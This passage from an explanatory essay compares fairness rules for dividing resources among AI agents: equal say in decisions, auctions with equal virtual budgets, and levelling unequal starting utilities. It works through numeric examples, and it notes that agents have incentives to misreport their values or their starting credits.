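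A stronger objection is that the rule can prevent a good compromise. Suppose A gets a reward of 1 from its favorite option and 0.99 from B's, while B gets 1 from its own favorite and nothing from A's. Always choosing B's favorite would reduce A's reward by only 0.01, but the rule still chooses each favorite half the time, which halves B's reward. Caiata and colleagues accept this result because they value representation in itself, and they cite research showing that people care about being heard even when they get a good outcome. It is less clear that software cares about being heard, though the users it represents may.

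Giving every agent an equal say also ignores what each one contributed. If agent A earns a budget and the group votes on how to spend it, A has no more influence than an agent that earned nothing. As with the Shapley value, an owner could gain influence by registering more agents.

### Auctions with equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving each user's agent the same starting amount of virtual currency and letting the agents bid for resources. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing an island's goods in an auction where everyone had equal money. Unlike proportional bidding with unequal budgets, this gives a richer user's agent no extra buying power.

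Suppose a computer has ten free hours in the morning and ten at night. Agent A values a morning hour at 3 and a night hour at 1, while agent B values every hour at 2. With 100 tokens each and a price of 10 tokens an hour, A buys the morning hours, worth 30 to it, and B buys the night hours, worth 20 to it. Splitting both periods equally would have given each agent a value of 20. Neither agent envies the other, because each could have bought the other's hours for the same 100 tokens.

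This is a fair way to divide a windfall that belongs to everyone equally. But if agents keep the tokens they earn or save, later auctions begin with unequal budgets. Resetting budgets before each auction restores equality, but it takes away those tokens and gives agents a reason to spend everything.

The proposal includes no experiment. Equal budgets also would not make agents equally good at using them. Many of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested bargained badly, so a user with such an agent might get little for the same number of tokens. With only a few bidders, an agent could also lower the price by understating what it wants.

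### Levelling unequal starting positions

Most of these rules divide what is available now, regardless of what the agents already have. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, instead use new resources to make up for unequal starting positions. One of their examples is ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that runs phone-based health programs for new mothers. It can make only a limited number of calls each week, and gives priority to less engaged mothers so that different groups end up at similar levels of engagement.

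In their model, each agent i starts with a utility bᵢ, and its total is bᵢ plus the value of what it receives. They adapt the EF1 standard to these totals, so that no agent should prefer another's total to its own after one object is removed from what the other received.

Unlike ordinary EF1, this standard can be impossible to meet even when all the objects are identical. Suppose A starts at 10 and values each of four objects at 10, while B starts at 1 and values each at 3. B needs at least three objects to avoid envying A. But if B gets three and A gets one, A has 20 and envies B, whose total A values at 21 even after removing one object (1 + 2 × 10). If B gets all four, A envies B even more. No division works because the two disagree about how many objects it takes to close the gap. Deciding whether an acceptable division exists is also computationally hard in general.

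Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker standard that can always be met, and a simple way to meet it. Agents take turns picking their favorite remaining object, but at first only those with the lowest starting utility may pick. Each other agent joins once everyone already picking has reached its utility. In this example, B picks three objects and reaches 10, then A joins and takes the last one. A finishes with 20 and B with 10, so the method gives the worse-off agent priority but does not guarantee equal results.

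Levelling differs most clearly from contribution rules when agents receive a windfall on top of what they have earned. Suppose A and B have earned 65 and 35 credits by the Shapley value, and then receive 20 more in four blocks of 5. Levelling gives all four blocks to B.

| Rule | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, if any group would have received the windfall | 75 | 45 |
| Shapley value, if the windfall came only because of A | 85 | 35 |
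| Shapley value for earnings, levelling for the windfall | 65 | 55 |
| A divides everything, with a guilt weight above 0.5 | 60 | 60 |

Levelling lets A keep what it has but counts those earnings against it when the next resource arrives. The model doesn't account for how a starting position arose, so A loses its turn whether its lead came from work, luck or a wealthy owner. A designer who wanted to compensate only for bad luck could leave earnings out of the starting utilities, but would then need to separate luck from effort, the same measurement problem that arises with contribution rules.

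Boehmer and Kreisel assume that the starting utilities are known and comparable. If agents reported their own credits, A would have a reason to understate its total. If it reported 45 credits instead of 65, B would take two blocks, then A and B would take one each. A would finish with 70 credits instead of 65, and B with 50 instead of 55.
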